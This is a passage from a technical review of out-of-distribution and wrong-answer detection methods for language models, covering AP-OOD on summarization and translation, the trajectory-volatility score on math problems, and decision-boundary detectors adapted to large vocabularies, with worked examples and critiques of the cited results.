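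In the toy case with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products wᵀz for a normal text are 2 and −2, so the tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted product is 1.93. The training tokens as a whole give the same value, so the squared distance is 0. For an abnormal text, both products are 0, so the weighted product is 0 and the squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7.

When β is 0, every exponential equals 1, so every token gets the same weight and the weighted average becomes the ordinary average. With D directions that match the covariance of the training data, the method is then identical to the old Mahalanobis distance (assuming all texts have the same length).

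### Training with and without outliers

The detector learns the vectors wⱼ while the summarizer or translator stays fixed. It minimizes this loss:

L = (average of d² over the training texts) − (log‖w₁‖² + … + log‖w_M‖²)

M is the number of directions, which need not equal D. The first term pulls familiar texts toward a distance of zero. On its own, it would make every vector zero, because that gives every text a distance of zero. The second term prevents this by penalizing short vectors.

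The two terms together recover the Mahalanobis scaling. Suppose β is 0, and let a be the length of a vector along a direction in which the training data has variance v. The vector contributes a²v − log a² to the loss, and this contribution is smallest when a² = 1/v. For a standard deviation of 2, the length is 0.5, as in the example.

However, the loss does not force the vectors to cover different directions. A vector at the length that minimizes the loss contributes 1 + log v to it, so narrow directions give a lower loss. In the example, both vectors could end up along the second coordinate, and the detector would no longer flag (4, 0) as unusual. A version trained with β = 0 can therefore do worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, even though the formula allows the two to be equal.

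If an operator has examples of other kinds of text, the detector can also learn from these outliers. Hofmann and colleagues treat exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is familiar. A familiar text adds d² to the loss, and an outlier adds −λ log(1 − exp(−d²)), where λ sets how much outliers count. With λ = 1, an outlier at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 and one at d² = 3 adds 0.05, so training pushes outliers away until they are reasonably far. This version of the loss drops the penalty on short vectors.

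### Results on the summarizer

The next table gives FPR95, the percentage of OOD texts that a detector wrongly accepts when Hofmann and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of BBC articles. Deep SVDD, an older method, trains a network to map familiar texts into as small a sphere as possible. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it uses averaged vectors.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Average |
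|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Input: Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| Input: AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Output: perplexity | 77.8 | 79.4 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 63.2 |
| Output: Mahalanobis distance | 89.5 | 49.1 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 41.5 |
| Output: Deep SVDD | 77.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| Output: AP-OOD | 29.6 | 28.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 16.3 |

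The main result is a drop on input vectors from 27.84% with Deep SVDD to 4.67% with AP-OOD. The abstract by Hofmann and colleagues on the conference website gives 27.77% and 5.91% instead. Nearly all the improvement comes from the two news collections, because the older detectors already caught the Reddit stories and the chats. On output vectors, Deep SVDD still did better than AP-OOD on Newsroom at this threshold.

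A comparison with another method cannot show that the weighting caused the improvement, since the methods differ in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues provide a better test in an appendix, where they vary only β. Giving all tokens the same weight (β = 0) made the detector far worse. On input vectors, its average FPR95 was 58.6%, compared with 4.0% at β = 0.25 and 18.2% at β = 2. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance also did better than the equal-weight version, at 39.7%, perhaps because the learned vectors crowded into the narrow directions.

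These runs still needed some OOD-like text, although Hofmann and colleagues describe them as unsupervised because the detector trained only on BBC articles. They chose β and the number of directions by checking which settings best detected a sample of web pages from C4. An operator with no such sample would have to guess the settings, and a bad guess could weaken detection, since a β of about 0.03 gave an FPR95 of 25.4%.

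Adding 10,000 C4 pages to the training data lowered AP-OOD's FPR95 on input vectors to 0.11%. Ren and colleagues' binary classifier reached 0.97% with the same pages, and the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 22.75%.

The binary classifier's result complicates the argument from the toy case, where no number of examples would have helped a detector. The classifier uses averaged vectors, yet it wrongly accepted only 1.8% of the CNN/DailyMail articles, so averaging had not erased the difference between BBC and CNN articles. A detector trained on examples of other texts could find that difference, but a distance fitted only to BBC articles mostly could not.

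AP-OOD takes longer than the Mahalanobis distance, but both are fast compared with generating a summary. For a batch of 32 articles, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds. The encoder took 28 milliseconds to read the articles, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds.

The learned weights do not explain why a text is unusual. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the most heavily weighted tokens in four OOD summaries and found it hard to trace the score to particular words. Removing one sentence at a time, as Ren and colleagues did, gives an operator a result that is easier to interpret.

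### Results on the translator

On translation, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 70.37%, compared with 77.08% for perplexity, the best of the older detectors that use the output. The table uses the same convention as before and includes only detectors that work on outputs. Entropy measures how widely the next-token probabilities are spread.

| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
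|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 44.9 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 26.4 |
| Subtitles | 51.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 49.4 |
| Medicine | 70.5 | 90.2 | 73.0 | 62.3 |
| Koran | 91.7 | 55.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| News comments, development set | 85.1 | 76.6 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| News comments, test set | 85.7 | 77.6 | 94.0 | 81.6 |
| Law | 90.8 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 88.2 |
| News articles, 2014 | 96.7 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 94.2 |
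| Average | 77.1 | 77.9 | 84.3 | 70.4 |

AP-OOD had the lowest average rate of wrongly accepted sentences, but entropy had a lower rate on four of the eight sets. AP-OOD's average would still be high, at 67.8%, without the law texts, which may not be OOD.

Training on examples of other text helped more than the new weighting did. With 100,000 ParaCrawl sentences as outliers, the binary classifier on averaged input vectors scored 55.3% (lower is better), while AP-OOD trained without outliers scored 75.3%. Adding the same outliers to AP-OOD's training lowered its score to 49.4%.

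### Does ambiguity explain the difference?

Hofmann and colleagues found that perplexity and entropy performed about as well as the feature-based detectors on translation but not on summarization. They attribute the difference to summarization being more ambiguous, since many different outputs are acceptable.

If four verbs would fit equally well at some point in a summary, even a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.25. This adds log 4 = 1.39 to the summary's total negative log-probability, however familiar the article is. In a translation where only one verb fits, the same value suggests that the model is predicting poorly. Ambiguity therefore adds noise to perplexity on summaries and can hide the effect of an unfamiliar input.

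The results only partly fit this explanation. The average AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.64 in summarization to 0.72 in translation. Entropy should have benefited too, but its average fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The average for the Mahalanobis distance on output vectors fell from 0.86 to 0.71, so perplexity caught up largely because the distances got worse. This comparison is rough because the two tasks have different test sets.

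Ambiguity also cannot explain why detection got harder on input vectors, where the average AUROC of AP-OOD fell from 0.99 to 0.75, because the encoder computes these vectors before the model writes anything. Ren and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the translation sets, which consist of single sentences, vary less from one another than collections of whole documents do. A short sentence about software may contain only one or two words that a news sentence would not, so any detector has little evidence to use.

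### The same detectors with different scores

Hofmann and colleagues also re-ran several detectors from the 2022 study. Some of their results agree well with the original ones and others do not. The table gives AUROCs, with "distance" meaning the plain Mahalanobis distance.

| Detector and test set | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.417 |
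| Perplexity, SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Input distance, CNN/DailyMail | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| Output distance, CNN/DailyMail | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| Output distance, Newsroom | 0.933 | 0.874 |
| Perplexity, information technology | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Perplexity, subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Perplexity, medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Perplexity, Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| Output distance, information technology | 0.900 | 0.911 |

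In the 2022 results, technical texts generally had lower perplexity than held-back training sentences, so they looked more familiar. In the re-run, however, perplexity was one of the better ways to detect them. A reversed sign cannot explain the difference, because correcting it would raise the 2022 score from 0.343 to only 0.657 and would make the two runs disagree on the Koran, where they now roughly agree.

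The two translators have the same basic design, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs about twenty times as much. They used 2 million steps with the Adafactor optimizer, while Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 steps with AdamW, both with a batch size of 1,024. Ren and colleagues' model had a BLEU score of 39.9 on the 2014 news articles. Hofmann and colleagues report no BLEU score for theirs.

The teams may also have generated the translations differently. Ren and colleagues used beam search, keeping ten candidate translations at each step and returning the one with the best length-adjusted probability. Hofmann and colleagues do not describe their procedure. Technical text contains many names and commands that a translator can copy unchanged, and a wide search might find more of these high-probability copies. That would lower the perplexity of technical texts, but neither team tested this.

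Other research suggests that a translator's softmax probabilities are a weak basis for detection. *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares them with a confidence estimate that the model learns during training. The learned estimate was lowest on specialist words such as "syndrome" and highest on punctuation and prepositions. The softmax probabilities did not show this pattern, and they were worse at separating out the OOD sets closest to the training data.

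A different translator cannot explain the gap on CNN/DailyMail, where both teams used PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC articles and got almost the same result for perplexity. But they fitted the output distance differently. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to the vectors of 10,000 human-written reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 sets of output vectors that the summarizer's decoder had generated.

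This could matter a great deal, because a Gaussian fitted to the model's own summaries reflects whatever errors the model tends to make on familiar articles. If the model sometimes copies a caption from a BBC article, a copied caption from a CNN article will look less unusual. Testing this would require fitting the distance both ways on the same model, which neither paper does. The cause of the disagreement is unknown for both the summarizer and the translator.

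Such disagreements occur with classifiers too. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that OOD results for image classifiers were unstable across three variations of the same network architecture.

AP-OOD's apparent improvement over the plain distance depends on which baseline result is used. On output vectors, AP-OOD's average AUROC over the four summarization sets is 0.964. The plain distance averaged 0.860 in the re-run but 0.962 in the original study, which would leave almost no improvement. The case for AP-OOD is stronger on input vectors, where it reached an AUROC of 0.975 on CNN/DailyMail. Both teams found the plain distance weak on that set, with AUROCs of 0.651 and 0.690.

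Whether ambiguity explains the results also depends on the study. In the original results, perplexity did worse on translation, the less ambiguous task, averaging 0.46 on the same eight translation sets and 0.71 on the same four summarization sets.

### A small language model

PEGASUS and the translators have an encoder and a decoder, but most chatbots have only a decoder, which both processes the request and generates the reply. Hofmann and colleagues ran one test on such a model, Pythia-160M, which has about 160 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They used the token vectors of the input and did not generate any text, so perplexity here measures how improbable the input itself is under the model.

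| OOD texts | AUROC: perplexity | AUROC: distance | AUROC: AP-OOD | FPR95: perplexity | FPR95: AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| Company annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 68.6% | 40.3% |
| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 65.2% | 57.4% |
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
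| Average | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 59.3% | 55.8% |

AP-OOD had the highest average AUROC, and the plain distance did worse than perplexity. At the usual threshold, AP-OOD was only slightly better than perplexity, and it missed 88% of the 4chan posts despite an AUROC of 0.88. This could happen if a small part of the Pile, which is a varied collection, gets very high outlier scores. Accepting 95% of the Pile would then require a threshold so high that most 4chan posts pass as well.

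Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on a few datasets may not hold for the many other inputs a system could receive, and that outliers chosen for training may not resemble later ones. They expect further difficulties with large language models. Developers often keep the training data secret, and it covers so much that text outside it is hard to find. These models are also trained in several phases on different data, so it is unclear what should count as in-distribution.

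## Language models solving mathematics: when different inputs lead to similar outputs

Mathematics may be harder for feature-based detectors than summarization or translation, because very different problems can have nearly identical answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with two language models in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. With Llama2-7B, distances computed from the question and from the answer both did worse than perplexity on problems very different from the training data, and neither did much better than guessing on problems similar to it. Their new score, based on how features change between layers, did far better, but it has done poorly in later tests outside mathematics.

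### Why the features might overlap

The integral of x from 1 to 3 is 4, and so is 1 + 3. Even when two answers differ, they consist mostly of the same digits and a few symbols, such as decimal points and root signs. Using Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found only 71 different tokens among the 2,395 in a set of number theory answers, compared with 1,065 in a sample of 2,500 tokens from translations. They call this overlap "pattern collapse". If the output features reflect the text, normal and OOD problems end up in the same region, where measuring distance cannot separate them.

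Wang and colleagues argue that input features reflect shared tokens more than shared mathematics, which limits their use for detection even though the questions differ much more than the answers. They used SimCSE, a separate model that turns a sentence into one vector, to compare "2+3+4=?" with other expressions. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.65 with "8-0+9=?", another simple arithmetic problem, but 0.83 with "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", an algebra problem.

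### Following the vector from layer to layer

A language model computes a new vector for each token at every layer, and Llama2-7B has 32 layers. The idea of scoring this whole path is older than the work on mathematics. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares a sample's path through the layers with a typical path from the training data. Wang and colleagues instead measure how unsteady the path is:

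1. At each layer, average the vectors of the output tokens (mean pooling).
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance f of this average from the training examples at the same layer.
3. Take the absolute difference between the distances at each pair of neighboring layers, and average these differences.

With layers numbered from 0 to L, the OOD score is

S = [|f₁ − f₀| + |f₂ − f₁| + … + |f_L − f_{L−1}|] / L

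They call it the TV score, for trajectory volatility. A high value suggests an OOD problem.

Suppose a model has three layers and its vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates.

| Layer | Training mean | Standard deviations | Familiar problem | Distance | OOD problem | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 and 2 | (3, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | (5, 4) | 9 + 4 = 13 |
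| 2 | (4, 4) | 1 and 1 | (5, 4) | 1 | (4, 5) | 1 |

The familiar problem scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the OOD problem scores (12 + 12)/2 = 12. A detector that used only the first or last layer would give both problems the same score.

However, the distances at the middle layer alone, 2 and 13, would also separate them. Wang and colleagues compare their score only with distances at the first and last layers, so their results don't show whether measuring fluctuation improves on the distance at a well-chosen single layer. The score would also miss an unusual problem whose distance stays the same across layers, since even a distance of 50 at every layer would give a score of 0.

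To explain why the paths should differ, Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that their volatilities are more likely to differ when all the paths end in the same place. The proof does not establish this. It treats the layers as independent draws from a uniform distribution over an infinite space, but no such distribution exists, and each layer's vector depends on the previous one. The proof also concerns the chance that two volatilities are exactly equal, which is normally zero for continuous quantities, wherever the paths end.

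Their measurements are better evidence. The vectors changed little between layers until about layer 20 in Llama2-7B. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again on familiar problems and stayed fairly large on OOD ones. The researchers suggest that the model finishes most of its reasoning earlier when a problem is familiar.

The formula is also difficult to apply in practice, because Llama2-7B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates and the experiments had only 360 training problems, too few for an invertible covariance matrix. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, notes that the released code instead uses a separate variance for each coordinate, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the squared deviations, rather than just adding the squared deviations. For deviations of 1 and 2 standard deviations, the ordinary squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5, while the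 code's version is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1. If the published results came from this code, they are for a somewhat different score from the one in the paper.

### Results on school and competition problems

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 360 word problems from MultiArith. A typical problem is to find how many cans a boy collected if he filled ten bags with four cans each. The other 240 were the in-distribution test set. Five other collections of word problems were the near-OOD sets, and five areas of MATH, a collection of competition problems, were the far-OOD sets.

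The table gives average AUROC and FPR95. As in the RAINPROOF experiments, FPR95 is the share of familiar problems wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones.

| Detector | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.79 / 81.4% | 0.60 / 88.9% | 0.71 / 78.3% | 0.67 / 76.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.86 / 53.1% | 0.59 / 86.1% | 0.81 / 64.5% | 0.74 / 72.4% |
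| Input distance | 0.76 / 67.9% | 0.60 / 84.7% | 0.86 / 49.3% | 0.83 / 52.9% |
| Output distance | 0.75 / 75.2% | 0.45 / 86.5% | 0.78 / 65.6% | 0.79 / 64.7% |
| TV score | 0.99 / 5.2% | 0.93 / 28.4% | 0.93 / 24.1% | 0.95 / 13.8% |

The TV score was clearly best in all four settings. Its weakest near-OOD result on Llama2-7B was on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. There it wrongly flagged 82.6% of familiar problems, compared with 12.9% to 17.4% on the other four near-OOD sets. MultiArith also contains many addition and subtraction problems, which may be why the two sets were hard to tell apart.

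Smoothing the score made it less reliable. It raised the far-OOD AUROC on GPT2-XL to 0.97 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC on Llama2-7B to 0.57, even though the researchers reported the best of five smoothing settings.

With fixed thresholds on Llama2-7B, the TV score caught 94.7% of far-OOD problems and 90.3% of near-OOD ones, while the input distance caught 73.4% and 71.7%. Choosing the thresholds required OOD examples, and these percentages do not count false alarms.

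In one of the best results, the TV score on GPT2-XL separated MultiArith from SingleOp with an AUROC of 0.99 and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of familiar problems. This is odd because SingleOp contains one-step problems, such as taking 26 bottle caps from 30, which should be easier than the training problems. The detector may have detected which collection a problem came from rather than whether the model could solve it.

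Wang and colleagues justify calling these sets OOD by showing that the models could not solve them before fine-tuning. Llama2-7B got only seven SingleOp problems right. Such a low score on one-step arithmetic may partly reflect the form of the untuned model's answers.

### Predicting which answers are correct

An operator would want the score to identify wrong answers as well as unfamiliar problems. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model's output contained the right number, then computed Kendall's rank correlation between correctness and each score. On Llama2-7B, the TV score had a correlation of 0.161 when familiar problems were mixed with far-OOD ones and 0.159 when they were mixed with near-OOD ones. The best older scores had correlations of 0.078 and 0.074, respectively.

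These correlations are low given how well the score separated the collections. If Llama2-7B had solved every familiar problem and no far-OOD problem, an AUROC of 0.99 would give a correlation of about 0.5 in a balanced sample. Correctness must therefore have matched the split between familiar and OOD problems only loosely. The researchers note that poor performance left few correct answers, which makes the estimates noisier. Because each correlation was computed over a mixture of familiar and OOD problems, it does not show whether the score can be used to identify wrong answers among the familiar ones.

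### Does the overlap come from the task?

The table gives one reason to doubt that mathematics itself is the cause. Both models received the same problems, with the same correct answers, but their results on the near-OOD sets differed. The output distance had an AUROC of 0.45 on Llama2-7B and 0.79 on GPT2-XL, and the input distance had 0.60 and 0.83. Overlap between the correct answers cannot explain these differences.

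The vocabulary could be part of the explanation. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for many multi-digit numbers, so GPT2-XL's answers may share fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues counted tokens only with Llama 2's vocabulary, so their figures don't show whether this is the case.

The plots of overlapping outputs do not settle the question either, because they show vectors from SimCSE rather than from the models that solved the problems. SimCSE encodes only the answer, so two problems with the answer 1 get the same output vector. Llama2-7B's vector for that answer also depends on the problem, so it could differ between the two.

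The training setup probably made the outputs more alike. MultiArith pairs each problem with a bare number, such as 40.0. With 10,000 steps of eight examples each, Llama2-7B went through the 360 problems about 220 times, and GPT2-XL did so more than 1,000 times. After that much training, a model may well answer any question with a short number.

The input baseline was also weak. Wang and colleagues took it from the model's first layer, which does little beyond looking up the tokens, whereas Ren and colleagues had used the last layer of the summarizer's encoder. A later layer might have separated the questions better.

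In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues treated each of the five MATH areas in turn as in-distribution and each of the other four as OOD, using SimCSE vectors of the questions. The 20 AUROCs average 0.69, but they depend heavily on which area is in-distribution. The AUROC was 0.88 when geometry was in-distribution and counting and probability was OOD, but 0.45 when the roles were swapped.

Two overlapping groups can produce this pattern if one is more spread out. Suppose both have a single feature centered at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If the narrow group is familiar, distance from the center gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the wide group is familiar, the AUROC is 0.20, because most OOD inputs lie close to the center. Counting and probability questions may be more varied than geometry questions.

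Multiple-choice questions provide another test, since every answer is A, B, C or D. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on one high-school subject at a time and treated seven other subjects as OOD. Perplexity barely worked, but the input distance did about as well as the TV score. Input features can therefore work even when in-distribution and OOD questions share the same possible answers.

### Layer-based scores outside mathematics

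Wang and colleagues expect their TV score to work on any task whose outputs overlap in this way. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested it on agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. The agents' outputs for familiar and OOD tasks overlapped heavily, but the score did little better than guessing.

| Detector | Phone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV score | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
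| Distance at the last layer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Distance at the best layer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These AUROCs provide the comparison missing from the mathematics experiments, and a single layer did much better than the TV score. The best layer's result may be inflated if the researchers chose that layer using the test data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the TV score failed because the agents reason in much the same way on every task.

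The accuracy of their own detector, which uses distances between input vectors and the center of the training data, again depended on the model. On phone tasks, it classified 99.8% of inputs correctly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33.1% with OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

Saghir found cases where the TV score ranked inputs backward. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with ordinary messages as in-distribution. The AUROC was 0.31 when the OOD texts were toxic chat, 0.30 for jailbreak attempts, 0.40 for hate speech and 0.53 for spam. When Saghir compared only texts of similar length, the AUROC for spam rose to 0.81, but toxic chat and hate speech still ranked backward, at 0.41 and 0.42. Saghir applied the score to input tokens and did not fine-tune the model, so this was not a replication, but it does show that OOD text need not produce larger fluctuations.

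Another of Saghir's tests shows that useful features can still give a backward ranking. It measured distance using nine summaries of a text's path through the layers. On hate speech, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples reached an AUROC of 0.64 with these features, while the distance reached 0.44. The center of the hateful tweets was farther from the reference than the center of the ordinary tweets, but the hateful tweets were more tightly packed, so they were closer to the reference on average. The same difference in spread could explain the lopsided results between areas of mathematics.

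### Models that write long solutions

Current reasoning models usually write a long solution before giving the answer, so most of their output is not a bare number. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this only indirectly, by repeating their comparison of MATH areas using SimCSE vectors of the written solutions supplied with the problems. The average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the questions, so the longer text did not help SimCSE much. A reasoning model's own vectors could give a different result.

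*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, by Sun, Dong and colleagues, found that different steps of a written solution occupy different regions of the feature space, and that these regions separate more clearly in deeper layers. Correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths at first and diverge in the late steps. The TV score could miss this divergence because it averages all the tokens at each layer before measuring anything. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) raises the same concern about coarse summaries and instead records changes separately for each token and layer.

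Detectors that follow individual steps also struggle with unfamiliar data. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the first wrong step in a solution. A version that relies on labels kept working on other models and datasets. The version meant for deployment, which needs no labels when it runs, beat older methods on familiar data, but its performance collapsed when the data changed. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the best layers to use may vary between model designs.

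These newer detectors look for wrong reasoning rather than unfamiliar problems. Repeating the original experiment on a leading model would also require new test sets. That model would already solve most of the school and competition problems used in 2024, so they would no longer count as OOD under the researchers' criterion.

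## Large vocabularies at full scale: classifier detectors used to catch wrong answers

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two feature-based detectors from image classifiers to a language model with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Both worked, including one that used the whole vocabulary. This is some evidence against the common explanation that classifier detectors struggle with text because the vocabulary is so large, but the detectors had to find wrong answers, which is a different task from finding unfamiliar inputs.

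### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call a fluent but false output a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues use the word for any incorrect answer, whatever its cause. Their detector has to detect whether a response belongs to the set of correct responses to a question, regardless of whether the question resembles the training data.

They see the two tasks as related because a classifier given an input from an unseen class still picks one of its known labels, which is a kind of hallucination. Both kinds of detector rely on signs that the model is uncertain, and an unfamiliar question probably makes a wrong answer more likely.

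But unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers only partly overlap. A model can get a familiar kind of multiplication wrong, and it can handle unfamiliar text well, as Darrin and colleagues' Spanish translator did with medical documents. An ideal OOD detector would flag only the medical documents, while an ideal wrong-answer detector would flag only the multiplication.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) notes that OOD researchers typically train a model on one dataset and test it on another, while hallucination researchers usually take a trained language model as it is. Liu and colleagues use questions from a single dataset and divide the answers into correct and incorrect. The AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Dividing answers this way avoids having to decide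 which texts count as OOD, which was a problem with the law texts in the translation experiments.

A score that is bad at detecting OOD inputs can still be good at catching wrong answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier's uncertainty shows whether it is unsure of the label, not whether the input is OOD. In one test, the language model BART was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on Multi-NLI was 96.3%. With thresholds that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI, so they clearly failed at OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have labeled many of those examples correctly, and a wrong-answer detector would then be right to accept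 them.

### Closeness to the chosen token, and distance from the others

Both adapted scores treat the model's output layer as a classifier. At each step the model computes a feature vector z. Every token v has a weight vector wᵥ and a constant bias bᵥ, and its logit is wᵥᵀz + bᵥ. Let t be the token with the highest logit and μ the average feature vector over the training data.

The first score comes from Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. It measures how closely z, seen from the average, points in the direction of the top token's weight vector:

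closeness = cos(wₜ, z − μ) × ‖wₜ‖

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when engineers keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. The feature vectors of each class contract toward a single point, and the direction from the overall average to that point matches the class's weight vector. Ordinary classifiers show a weaker version of the pattern. Inputs from known classes tend to lie closer to a weight vector than inputs from unseen classes do.

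The theory only partly applies to language models. In complete neural collapse, the class directions also lie at equal angles, as far apart as possible. K directions need at least K − 1 dimensions for this, and a language model has far fewer feature dimensions than tokens. Liu and Qin also added a term for feature-vector length, because closeness alone works less well when classes cluster weakly, as they do in one of their ImageNet classifiers. The language-model version omits this term.

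The second score comes from Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. It measures how far z would have to move before another token c overtook the top token:

distance to c = [(wₜ − w_c)ᵀz + bₜ − b_c] / ‖wₜ − w_c‖

This is the gap between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. It can be an underestimate, because a third token might have the highest logit at the point where c overtakes t. It is exact for the nearest boundary. The boundary score is the average distance over the alternative tokens, divided by ‖z − μ‖. For both scores, a low value suggests a wrong answer.

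Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). There are no biases, and μ is (0, 0).

| Feature vector | Logits of A, B and C | Closeness to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 15, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| (4.8, 1.4) | 14.4, 5.6, −5.6 | 2.88 | 1.76 | 4.00 | 0.58 |

A wins in both cases, but the second vector has turned toward B. The boundary score drops only slightly because the vector has also moved away from C. If B were the only alternative, the score would drop from 0.60 to 0.35.

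Dividing by ‖z − μ‖ corrects for length. The vector (9.6, 2.8) points in the same direction as (4.8, 1.4) but is twice as far from both boundaries. It would look more certain than (5, 0) without the division, which gives it the same score as (4.8, 1.4), 0.58.

On an ImageNet classifier, the boundary score had an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.820 for the MSP and 0.552 for the Mahalanobis distance.

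To score a whole answer, Liu and colleagues average either score over all its tokens.

### A substitute for the training average

The first of three obstacles they describe is computing μ, the average over the training data. Even an operator with access to a language model's training data would have too much of it to average, and a small sample of such varied text could give a biased result.

They replace μ with the point at which the model is most undecided, meaning the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. It can be calculated from the output layer alone:

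z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb

W contains all the weight vectors and b all the biases. P subtracts the average over tokens, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. Suppose z has one coordinate, token A has weight 1 and bias 1, and token B has weight −1 and no bias. Their logits, z + 1 and −z, are equal at z = −0.5, so −0.5 is the substitute for μ.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where you would find a revolving door that also serves as a security measure (a bank). The model writes out some reasoning before it chooses an answer. The closeness score had an AUROC of 0.661 with the substitute and 0.628 with an average computed from CSQA training questions, compared with 0.632 for perplexity.

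This is weak evidence for the formula, because Llama's output layer has no biases, which puts z* at the origin. The test therefore compared subtracting one task's average with subtracting nothing. With z* at the origin, the closeness score on this model equals the largest logit divided by the length of z, so it is a rescaled MaxLogit. The comparison did not include plain MaxLogit, so it is unclear how much the rescaling adds.

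### Is the size of the vocabulary the obstacle?

The second obstacle is the size of the vocabulary. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues contrast ImageNet's roughly 1,000 labels with Llama's 128,256 tokens, and expect that using every token will add noise and computation. In the middle of an English sentence, a rare symbol is always far from being chosen, so the distance to its boundary is not very informative. They therefore average only over the k tokens with the highest logits after the top one.

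The table shows the AUROC of the boundary score on CSQA for different values of k. Perplexity reached 0.6323.

| Alternatives used (k) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6864 |
| 10 | 0.6876 |
| 100 | 0.6918 |
| 1,000 | 0.6924 |
| 10,000 | 0.6887 |
| 100,000 | 0.6826 |
| All | 0.6815 |

On ImageNet, Liu and Qin had found that the same score kept improving as they added alternatives, up to all 999. Here it peaked at the top 1,000 tokens, but using the whole vocabulary lowered AUROC by only 0.011 and still beat perplexity by 0.049. With 1,221 test questions, chance alone typically shifts an AUROC of this size by 0.015 or more. Comparing two settings on the same questions is less noisy, so the small decline may still be real.

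The version of the classifier detector that uses every token did not fail, so a large vocabulary is not always enough to defeat such a detector.

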